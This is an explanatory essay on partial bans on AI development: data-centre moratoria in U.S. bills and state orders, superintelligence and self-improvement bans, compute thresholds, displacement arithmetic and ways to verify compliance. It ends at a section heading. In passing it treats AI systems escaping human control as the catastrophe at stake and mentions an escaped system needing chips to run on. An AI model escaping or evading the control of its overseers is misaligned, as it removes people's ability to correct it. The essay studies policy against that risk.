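# Partial bans on AI development: whether they would work, and whether they distract from other measures against catastrophe

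## What a partial ban is and what it would have to achieve

A partial ban on AI development is a law that forbids only part of the work, such as building new data centres or training models above a certain size. Supporters want such bans to lower the chance of a catastrophe, by which they usually mean AI systems killing people on an enormous scale or permanently escaping human control. Critics reply that the bans would fail, are unnecessary, or would take political effort away from better measures.

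U.S. legislators took up partial bans in 2026. In March Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a set of protective laws. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks (summarised in Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Late that month Representative Ro Khanna announced a planned bill against AI models that improve themselves (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). On 19 November campaigners from Ban RSI, who oppose using AI to build better AI, rallied outside the offices of the developer Anthropic. Congress has passed none of these proposals. In early December Sanders was still pressing for a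 superintelligence ban on the Senate floor, according to Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

### How developers make a frontier model

Each of these proposals targets a different stage in making a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The first stage is hardware. A handful of companies design chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once, and even fewer can manufacture them. Operators then wire the chips together, often by the tens of thousands, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. A large developer can use chips from several suppliers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted from Anthropic's presentation to investors that the company trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips.

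Researchers meanwhile test ideas on small models, such as a new arrangement of the network or a cleaner set of training text. This work produces much of the algorithmic progress in AI, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. In the main training run that follows, software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that it predicts its training text better. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. In further training, the model attempts tasks and software reinforces the successful attempts, which turns a text predictor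 into a system that can write programs or run experiments.

Inference is running a model after it has been trained. It uses much the same chips as training, so an inspector cannot tell from a data centre being busy whether it is serving customers or training a new model. The trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. Researchers now also use inference to help build the next model. If AI systems came to do that research themselves, and the better systems they produced did the same, the result would be recursive self-improvement, the "RSI" in the campaign's name.

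### What a ban can limit

The March bill limits an input, but existing data centres could still train whatever they have the capacity to train. A compute threshold instead limits the size of training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarised a 2023 debate in which people who disagreed about nearly everything else agreed that a successful pause would forbid models above some compute threshold, such as the training compute of GPT-4, with smaller models either unrestricted or regulated by an agency like the one that approves drugs. The Sanders and Casar bill targets a kind of system, defined by what it can do, regardless of hardware. Ban RSI targets a research activity. It would forbid large companies from using any model more powerful than today's for AI research, but researchers could continue using the tools they already have.

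A ban can also be limited by territory or duration. These differ from the other limits because every ban has a territory and a duration, whether or not its drafters gave them much thought. A ban that binds only American companies is limited by territory. A moratorium is a ban meant to be temporary, ending on a set date or when stated conditions hold. Actual bills combine different limits. For example, a bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced development only until a new federal regulator has rules in place.

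Leahy and Alfour, who criticise the data-centre moratorium and want a wider ban, draw a further distinction that applies to the whole list. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* separates superintelligence from its precursors, meaning the chips, techniques and present-day systems needed to build it. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if it acts alone, since they believe nobody could control it and so a country gives up nothing by banning it. Precursors have military and commercial uses, and they want limits on these to take effect only once enough countries have joined. If they are right, a country would give up little by banning superintelligence itself, but inspectors can see only the precursors, so officials would have to recognise superintelligence before it existed.

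### Halts, regulation and the licence that nobody gets

A comprehensive halt is an internationally verified stop to general AI progress. The model case is the treaty proposed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), which includes an international monitoring body, a ban on large training runs and restrictions on research. Like a partial ban, the halt its supporters want would still allow some AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), from the companion website to a book that argues for a halt, would let people keep current chatbots and self-driving cars, with room for medical AI under oversight. How much else could continue would depend on how well governments could verify that nobody was using AI chips to develop more capable systems.

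Such a halt is comprehensive because it tries to close every known route to more capable general AI, everywhere, and to prevent new ones from being found, which is why it also restricts research. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* argues that if someone found a way to train powerful AI on consumer hardware, controls would have to become far more intrusive and would fail sooner. A partial ban deliberately leaves at least one route open.

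A partial ban also differs from ordinary regulation, which attaches duties to an activity without forbidding it. For example, under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, the federal standards agency NIST would track AI self-improvement, and developers could continue to pursue it.

The line between a partial ban and a licensing rule can be unclear. Khanna's bill would forbid self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, so it would start as a ban and then become a licensing rule, or remain a ban if the agency approved nobody. Astral Codex Ten counts that last possibility in regulators' favour, arguing that they do prevent bad things because they prevent good things as well. Its main example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the essay overstates the record when it claims that under the commission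 the country had no major nuclear accident after 1975 and built no new plant until 2023. Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, and utilities brought dozens of reactors into service after 1975, mostly from projects already under way. San Francisco housing, which the essay also cites, is a better example because the law there permits building but regulators approve very little of it.

A licence that nobody gets has the same effect on development as a ban. In law it is a little different, because an agency can begin to approve applications without a new vote in Congress, and an applicant can usually challenge a refusal in court. A workable test is whether a developer could do anything, with existing knowledge, to obtain permission. A law that requires a list of security measures and tests is therefore regulation, while a law that requires proof that a superintelligent system would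 stay under control is a ban, because nobody at present knows how to supply that proof. The March bill is plainly a ban by this test, since a data-centre builder can do nothing to satisfy it. Only Congress can lift the moratorium, by passing laws on matters such as product review and the sharing of economic gains, and by expressly ending it. The difference also matters to some critics of bans. Matthew Barnett opposed most kinds of pause in the 2023 debate, partly because supposedly temporary bans tend to become permanent, but he was still willing to consider licensing.

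### Four conditions for a ban to work

A ban needs a definition that covers what is dangerous and little else. Bans on kinds of system are the hardest to define. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would prohibit. If so, officials would have to either shut down existing products or enforce the law selectively. A definition can also be too narrow. Nora Belrose, whose case against a pause is quoted in Astral Codex Ten, expected law-abiding labs to get around any definition of a "frontier" model on technicalities, for instance with models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Inputs are easier to define, because drafters can use engineering quantities such as megawatts.

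Authorities must also be able to detect violations. A data centre that uses as much power as a town is hard to hide, but a training run inside it is easier to hide, and a new idea about how to train is easier still. Scher acknowledges that verifying compliance is difficult, particularly when inspectors must distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work, and even advocates of a research ban grant that no law can stop scientists from thinking. Ban RSI offers a partial answer. It would require the most powerful models to have safeguards that block their use for AI research, both inside and outside the company, and would have testers attack those safeguards to show that they hold. Inspectors could then test a model's behaviour repeatedly and would not need to monitor every researcher.

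A ban can also cause displacement, the movement of a banned activity to a place, actor or method that the ban does not cover. Some displacement is nearly certain, but it does not by itself make a ban fail. Suppose a ban removes an amount B of dangerous activity, a share d of it reappears outside the ban's coverage, and each displaced unit is r times as dangerous as the original. The net reduction in danger is then B(1 − dr). If half the activity moves and is just as dangerous as before, the ban keeps half its value. If half moves and is twice as dangerous, the ban achieves nothing. If dr is greater than 1, the ban does harm.

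Much of the disagreement about displacement is over these two numbers, which are hard to estimate before a ban exists. Leahy and Alfour in effect argue that d is high for a data-centre moratorium, because companies could put the money into better algorithms, run stronger models at existing sites or build abroad. To support the point about algorithms, they cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Part of that nearly 600-fold fall comes from cheaper hardware, so it overstates the gain from better algorithms alone. Belrose was more worried about r, because she expected secret labs to put less emphasis on safety than legal ones, and the least cautious researchers to be the first to leave for countries without a pause.

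Finally, someone has to use the time gained. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* suggests using it to improve security around biology laboratories and to improve alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend. A ban alone would do neither. Timing also matters. Most participants in the 2023 debate thought an immediate six-month pause was useless, because companies would need longer to prepare their next large model anyway. Some preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous, when alignment researchers would have better models to study, though they admitted that nobody might recognise the moment.

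### What would count as working

How strictly these conditions apply depends on what the ban is for. A ban meant to stop a technology for good has to meet the requirements on definition, detection and displacement almost perfectly for as long as the technology remains dangerous. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone could manage this for more than a few decades, since chips and methods keep improving. The essay describes a test with a forecasting tool that gave 2040 for the arrival of transformative AI, in which even drastic limits on computing power pushed the date no later than 2070. These are rough figures from 2023, and AI has advanced quickly since, but they illustrate how a ban that fails to stop a technology permanently might still delay it substantially.

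A ban with gaps is enough if the goal is delay, provided that the gaps are small enough and somebody uses the extra time. Some opponents count only a permanent stop as success. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists as a common objection the claim that slowing AI is futile because everyone will probably die a few years later. That claim assumes that nothing useful happens in those years, which supporters of delay deny.

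A ban can also be worth having for the means of control it creates. The March bill would have the Secretary of Energy inspect data centres and publish quarterly reports on them, and the superintelligence bill would create a federal agency to monitor frontier systems. The records and trained inspectors would be useful to a later, stricter regime even if the original ban had slowed nothing. The Ban RSI campaign wants only to prevent AI progress from accelerating, and says it could continue at its present pace. The campaign would prefer a full pause but sees this as an easier first step. Its ban could therefore achieve its aim without stopping AI.

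### Three criticisms that are easy to run together

The objection that a partial ban would fail concerns the ban's effects. The objection that it is not needed concerns the danger and what existing or alternative measures already do about it. The objection that it distracts concerns crowding out, in which one measure loses support, attention or legislative time because people adopted or promoted another. To establish crowding out, a critic has to show what legislators and campaigners would otherwise have done.

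None of these claims implies another. A data-centre moratorium could fail because construction moved abroad, even if the danger was real and no better bill was pending. A superintelligence ban could be fully obeyed and draw almost no attention from other measures, yet be unnecessary because nobody was close to building superintelligence. And an effective, necessary ban might still be a mistake if it took up the only session in which Congress would have passed something stronger.

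Some of these objections fit together better than others. "Too weak to matter" fits easily with "distracts", since a symbolic ban takes up time in hearings and may leave voters thinking the problem is solved. It is harder to combine with the complaint that the same ban would be ruinous. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, comes close to this pairing when it warns that a US ban would sacrifice benefits and give China an advantage without eliminating the underlying risks. That position is consistent only if much of the banned activity would move from the US to other countries.

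The two objections that fit together worst are "not needed" and "distracts", when the first is made because the risk of catastrophe is low. If there is hardly any risk, the ban can't distract from any important measure against catastrophe. It might still distract from privacy or jobs, but that is a different objection. The two fit together well when the critic thinks the danger is real but the ban addresses the wrong part of it. Salib (2026) argues this way in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warning that a fixation on insignificant paths to catastrophe could lead people to overlook the significant ones.

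Some critics say that a partial ban would fail and also distracts from a comprehensive halt. Whether their argument holds also depends on why the ban would fail. The argument is sound if activity would move to countries outside the ban, since a treaty that bound those countries would prevent the move. But if inspectors cannot tell forbidden research from permitted research, the treaty would have the same problem in more countries.

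## Bans on building data centres

A ban on building data centres is meant to limit computing power and thereby slow progress toward dangerous systems. Both steps have to work. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge calls this a "double-bank shot", a billiards stroke in which the ball must come off two cushions. The approach appeals to campaigners partly because violations are easy to spot.

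### The federal bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented their March bill as a pause on AI itself. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but the bill's Senate text regulates only buildings and hardware.

The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI computing, meaning either a supply of 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack of servers or cooling that brings liquid to individual components. Power density is a sensible thing to measure because AI chips sit close together and run hot, and a rack of current ones can draw more than 100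 kilowatts. Adjoining sites under common ownership count as one, so a developer could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into small neighbouring buildings.

Purser objects that these tests cover too much. Ordinary business and cloud data centres can have the same features, and AI made up only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025. For preventing a catastrophe, covering too much is a smaller problem than covering too little, because an operator could later fill a hall built for bank records with AI chips. But the wider coverage raises the ban's economic cost and gives more companies a reason to oppose it.

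The bill also covers upgrades. Construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed", which would stop half-finished projects as well as new ones. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old racks with newer ones would probably count. This matters because companies could otherwise keep adding computing power at existing sites by installing newer chips, which do more work for the same electricity.

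The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, preventing job losses from AI, and sharing the wealth that AI companies generate. Congress would also have to ensure that later data centres did not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that they created union jobs and had the consent of the communities they affected. Purser calls this a "progressive policy grab bag". Only product approval bears directly on catastrophe, and the bill requires it only before release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. Congress could therefore meet every condition and let construction restart with much of the danger still in place. However, such a long list of conditions would be hard to meet, which would suit supporters who mainly want delay.

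The bill would require quarterly reports on at least finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. The list does not include how many chips a site holds or what the operator uses them for, information that a later limit on AI training would need. The bill sets no fines, but the Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance.

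Its export controls are much stricter than the rest of the text might suggest. From the day of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, and of products containing them, for use in AI data centres in any country without laws comparable to those on the list above. The United States itself would not meet that standard on the first day, because the moratorium is meant to bring about those laws, and probably no other country would either. The clause would therefore begin as a nearly worldwide ban on American exports of AI hardware. It has no end date, so it would outlast the moratorium.

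Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy and commerce, has also backed a national moratorium, though Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the bill as unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Both versions lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

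### What the states have done

New York has gone furthest. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the country's first statewide pause in July 2026, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026). Her order applies to data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Forkast reported that it stops state environmental reviews of new projects for up to a year while a state agency studies how these sites affect energy demand, water supplies and electricity bills. The governor's office told Tech Brew that the threshold allows smaller data centres serving places like hospitals.

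The New York order is much narrower than the federal bill. It withholds permits, so developers who already have them can keep building and others can apply in another state. Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium* says that the immediate effect on national growth might be limited, and that the order matters mainly as an example to other states.

About a quarter of the planned American build-out of AI infrastructure is due to go to Texas, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and froze approvals to power up large new ones. Connection requests in the state had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). That is several times the state's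 record peak demand, so developers could never have built most of what they had asked for. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, had already planned to review several of the proposals, and that Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements.

In September Abbott added a freeze on environmental permits. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that in October two advocacy groups found some construction permits had still gone through the state's automated filing system. The agency then suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made applicants file on paper. It is mildly encouraging that outsiders detected the failure within weeks, but the episode suggests that officials had not carried out the order very carefully.

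Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and the agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November. One of the first went to a gas-fired power plant of about 750 megawatts for a SpaceX data centre. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) says the August freeze on grid approvals was to last until the state completed its audit. ERCOT plans to publish its findings on 10 December. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She could replace Abbott's directives immediately, but Mesa notes that bills passed in the spring would generally not take effect until September 2027.

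Maine nearly acted before either of them. Its bill, LD 307, would have banned data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, and the House vote to override her, 72 to 65, fell well short of two-thirds, according to Budion (2026), in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*. In her veto letter, quoted by the Office of Governor Janet Mills in *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed a bill that exempted a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The local authorities badly wanted that project, and many data-centre bans are likely to face the same pressure, because the people who lose out when a project is cancelled live in one place and can name what they lost.

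### Where the blocked projects go

People who expect little from these bans usually argue that companies can build elsewhere. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* states that "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will." Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects and is worried about catastrophic risk, has the impression that the big companies mostly don't bother to fight local opposition. A data centre needs power and empty land, and America has plenty of both. When one county rejects a project, other counties are usually competing for it.

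AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, from the other side of the debate, describes a data-centre project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, close enough to affect the air the same people breathe. In the terms of the earlier formula, nearly all of the activity moved and it was exactly as dangerous as before, so the local victory did almost nothing to prevent catastrophe.

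Purser finds the same pattern between countries. Singapore paused new data-centre development from 2019 to 2022 because of concerns about energy and land. Building continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have together committed billions of dollars to sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This is consistent with displacement but doesn't show how much occurred, because demand across Southeast Asia was growing anyway and the companies would have built some of those sites even if Singapore had stayed open. The case is also a better guide to a ban in a single American state than to one across the whole United States, because Singapore is a small city with much larger neighbours nearby and had no power over where the chips went.

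Moving a project does delay it. Power is the main bottleneck, and a developer who changes state may have to apply for a new grid connection behind everyone already waiting. According to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026), Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that protesters blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The research firm Gartner expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030, or somewhat over a trillion dollars a year. If all 75 projects had been cancelled, with as many again each quarter, the loss would be a sizeable part of that spending. Anyone who says that local opposition barely slows AI is therefore assuming that most of the projects go ahead later or elsewhere. The count does not show how many did, because it combines blocked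 and delayed projects.

### Slowing AI use and slowing AI capability

Permanently cancelling a data centre project may still have little effect on how capable AI becomes. Masley estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, many far from large populations, and he knows of no local or state restriction that has blocked one. He thinks opposition mostly changes where data centres for inference are built. Blocking those makes AI slower, more expensive and harder to get, while the training runs that worry him continue. He considers this a bad trade-off for safety, because the models keep improving while the public has less experience of what they can do.

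He is probably right about the near term, but training and inference are hard to separate because they share chips. A company that is short of inference capacity has to take chips from its researchers or turn customers away, which leaves it less revenue to spend on the next model. Developers also use inference to improve their models, both for the practice attempts in later training and for AI agents that help with research. Much of this work can run at several sites at once, so a data centre planned for chatbots could contribute to the next frontier model. A long shortage would therefore slow capability gains somewhat. It would slow ordinary use first, though, since a company that expects its survival to depend on having the best model will cut its customers' capacity before its researchers'.

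Slower use could itself have some safety value, since criminals need access to an AI system to misuse it, and a system that escaped its owners would need chips to run on. But a data-centre ban would target either danger poorly, because it makes AI scarcer for everyone without singling out the people or systems most likely to cause harm.

A ban on building data centres is close to the reverse of what one would design to stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people keep using it. David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that a moratorium on data centres "isn't enough" and that governments should act on chips. Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international pause on AI development. He and 26 other researchers propose to halt production of the chips used for training and to make "inference-only"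 chips instead, which could only run approved models. People could keep using the AI they have, and a stolen or smuggled inference-only chip would be no help in building something stronger. The plan also has to deal with the chips already in use, and Krueger's team calculates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of them. This is far more ambitious than refusing building permits, and it depends on nobody finding a way around the restriction built into the new chips.

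A construction ban might make training harder to control. Masley points out that regulators are lucky that frontier training is concentrated at a few enormous sites that give off a lot of heat. If size limits pushed developers toward many small buildings, inspectors would have more trouble finding the important training runs. The federal bill guards against this better than New York's order does, because it covers sites of any size that develop or run AI at scale.

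### How much delay

Masley also reports an estimate from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centres elsewhere. Masley thinks this is unrealistic, and if he is right, the delay would be even shorter. He does not give Narayanan's other assumptions, but simple arithmetic shows how a one-year ban can delay progress by only hours.

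If the computing power available to frontier developers quadruples every year, it grows by about 0.016 per cent every hour. A state ban that removes 0.1 per cent of the total would then cause a delay of about six hours, the time growth takes to make up the loss. If computing power multiplies by g each year, losing a share s of it causes a delay of −ln(1 − s)/ln g years. With fourfold annual growth, Narayanan's figure of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to losing roughly 0.08 to 0.16 per cent.

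If a national freeze cut annual growth in computing power from fourfold to twofold, developers would have twice their starting computing power after one year. Without the freeze, they would have reached that level in six months. The freeze would therefore delay them by six months in its first year, about 700 times as long as the state ban did, and by another six months in its second. A freeze that stopped growth altogether would delay them by a full year for each year it lasted.

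Almost all of the gap between hours and months comes from how much computing power each ban is assumed to remove. The state ban in this example removes a thousandth of the total and the national freeze removes half, and neither number is a measurement. The result would be quite different for a state due to receive a large part of the new building, such as Texas. In a simplified case, only American capacity matters, it is due to quadruple within a year, and Texas is due to receive a quarter of the addition. If a one-year ban in Texas blocked all of that quarter and none of it moved elsewhere, capacity would reach 3.25 times its starting level instead of four, a delay of about eight weeks. If other states built nine-tenths of the blocked capacity on time, the delay would shrink to five days. Narayanan's figure is therefore plausible for a typical small state but is not a reliable guide to Texas,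 where the result depends mostly on how much of the building moves.

These numbers also depend on how soon a ban has an effect. Most data centres opening in the coming year already have their permits, so a one-year pause on permits, like New York's, would have almost no effect until after that year. The federal bill would have an effect much sooner because it would stop construction already under way.

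The calculation also assumes rapid growth, which investors have begun to doubt. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that AI shares were falling before the November elections because people had realised that revenue was unlikely to match investment. Gartner expects the $7 trillion of spending to bring in only $3.6 trillion. If growth would have been threefold without a freeze, cutting it to twofold would cause a delay of about four and a half months instead of six. If lack of money had already reduced growth to twofold, a freeze that permitted twofold growth would cause no delay.

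Better methods would also shorten both delays by the same proportion. If algorithmic progress added a further threefold gain each year and the bans did not slow it, the national freeze would cause a delay of a little over three months and the state ban one of about three and a half hours. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage would probably slow algorithmic progress too, and the delay from the national freeze would then be between three and six months.

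Some of the delay could disappear when the ban ends. If chip factories kept producing and their customers stored the chips they could not install, this would create a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump once the ban lifts. This risk is smaller for a construction ban than for a ban on training, because the stored chips would still need buildings and electricity, which take time to provide. Developers could shorten that wait by securing land and power plants during the ban.

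### A national freeze with export controls

Masley says the main way he could be wrong is if opposition to data centres led to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. AI Now reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for electricity, air and water. It describes a collective action problem in which a town that refuses a data centre can still end up paying higher bills when the next town accepts it. AI Now argues that only a federal rule stops developers from moving to the next district. This argument applies equally well to catastrophic risk. AI Now wants the federal moratorium to have a time limit, so that states and utility regulators can write permanent rules in the meantime, and it wants Congress to leave them free to set stricter ones.

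A national ban could also push construction elsewhere, which is why the export clause matters so much. Without it, American companies could ship their chips to friendlier countries and build there. Purser expects them to do this and mentions the Gulf states. Data-centre capacity across the Middle East is projected to grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years, an increase equal to only about three plants the size of the one Texas has just approved for SpaceX. Companies shut out of the United States would no doubt try to build faster than that, but *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued in April that events in the United Arab Emirates had already weakened the case for relying on sites there. So displacement would be slower and less complete under a national ban than under a state one, even without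 export controls, though companies could still build a great deal abroad over several years.

Purser objects that the controls misuse American leverage over advanced chips, which the country could instead use to get agreement on AI safety. The bill would use that leverage to demand union labour and community vetoes from foreign governments, most of which would refuse. Long-lasting controls also encourage other countries to develop their own chips. This is a good argument against the conditions attached to the clause but a weaker one against the clause itself, and Purser supports aggressive chip export controls as a separate measure. Congress could keep the controls and reduce the conditions to those that concern dangerous AI.

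Some critics think the bill would do too little, but Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier oppose it because they think it would do too much. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, they argue that politicians would end up rationing progress, because computing is the foundation of AI development and so "pausing data centers is pausing AI". That claim is plainly wrong for a state moratorium and exaggerated for the federal bill, which bans upgrades and includes an export clause. Under the federal bill, existing sites would continue to train models and researchers would continue to improve their methods, but both would have far less computing power than they expected. Much of that effect depends on the export clause, which chip companies would lobby hardest to remove. Without it, the United States would be repeating Singapore's pause on a larger scale.

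## Limits on the size of training runs

A compute threshold forbids only training runs above a set size, whereas a ban on building data centres restricts computing power for every use. Under a threshold, companies could keep building data centres and serving their existing models, so the public would lose much less. The threshold would also more directly restrict the next, more capable model, which is what campaigners fear. But the compute needed to reach any given level of ability falls every year, and nobody knows how fast.

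### Why compute stands in for danger

Ideally a law would forbid models with dangerous abilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and waiting until afterwards may be too late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a comprehensive halt. They would have preferred to limit abilities but settled for compute as "an available proxy".

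The proxy has some basis, because more compute usually produces a more capable model when the methods stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Compute is also easy to count, so a developer can use the rule of thumb given earlier to work out before starting whether a run is legal.

Training runs near the frontier also need large sites and chips from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that monitored these companies could follow nearly every new chip from the factory to its owner.

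Regulators already use compute thresholds to trigger rules lighter than a ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. An American executive order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ until the government revoked it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither rule deals with inference.

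Compute measures the size of a training run but is a poor guide to its purpose. A huge run might produce a harmless weather model, while a small one on the wrong biological data might be dangerous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say only that the size of a run is "sometimes a proxy for risk". Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), goes further and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The treaty has exemptions for harmless large runs, such as those for self-driving cars and medical technology, but its only way to cover small dangerous runs is to set the threshold low.

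### The proposed thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a threshold above which training would be illegal. The four are the treaty, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest.

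The last column below gives a rough idea of what each number means in practice, assuming 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that policy papers use as a unit of computing power.

| Proposal | Banned above (operations) | Licensed or monitored above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 28 hours |
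| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 3.2 years |

The treaty would forbid the example model described earlier, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the other three proposals would allow it. Many developers had already trained models above the treaty's threshold when it was drafted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 somewhere between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴.

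Scher and colleagues chose such a low number because nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and they expect better methods to produce more capable models from runs of the same size. They describe their numbers as best guesses. A threshold of 10²⁷ forbids much less, so it would be easier to enact, but it leaves much less margin if danger begins at a smaller scale than its proponents expect.

### Catching forbidden runs

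A low threshold is also harder to enforce. Satellites can usually identify a data centre with 10,000 or more H100s by its cooling equipment, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but smaller sites increasingly look like ordinary commercial buildings. A forbidden run of 10²⁷ operations would take 10,000 chips more than three years, while 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ in less than two weeks. Governments that chose the lower threshold would therefore have to rely on records of where the chips went.

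Those records are fairly good but incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It located only 15 per cent of the total at particular sites, but it looked only for large, visible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that a government determined to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed. But their limit on what satellites can detect rests on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

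Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the operator records every job and inspectors rerun a sample on a computer that both sides trust. The inspectors then add up the unexplained chip-hours and check that the total is too small for a forbidden run.

Another method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group that serves customers only has to send out text, but groups that train a model together have to exchange far larger updates. Slow connections would therefore allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of verification is difficult, because most methods need years of development and a state would try hard to defeat them. They also think inspectors with physical access could make up for much of the missing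 technology.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) reach a similar view in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They rate data-centre controls as technically ready, and controls built into chips as still without working prototypes. Inspectors on site could therefore enforce a threshold at first, but under an international agreement countries would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of the most valuable buildings in the world. A national law would need less, since a government can demand records from its own companies and protect employees who report violations.

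### How fast better methods erode a threshold

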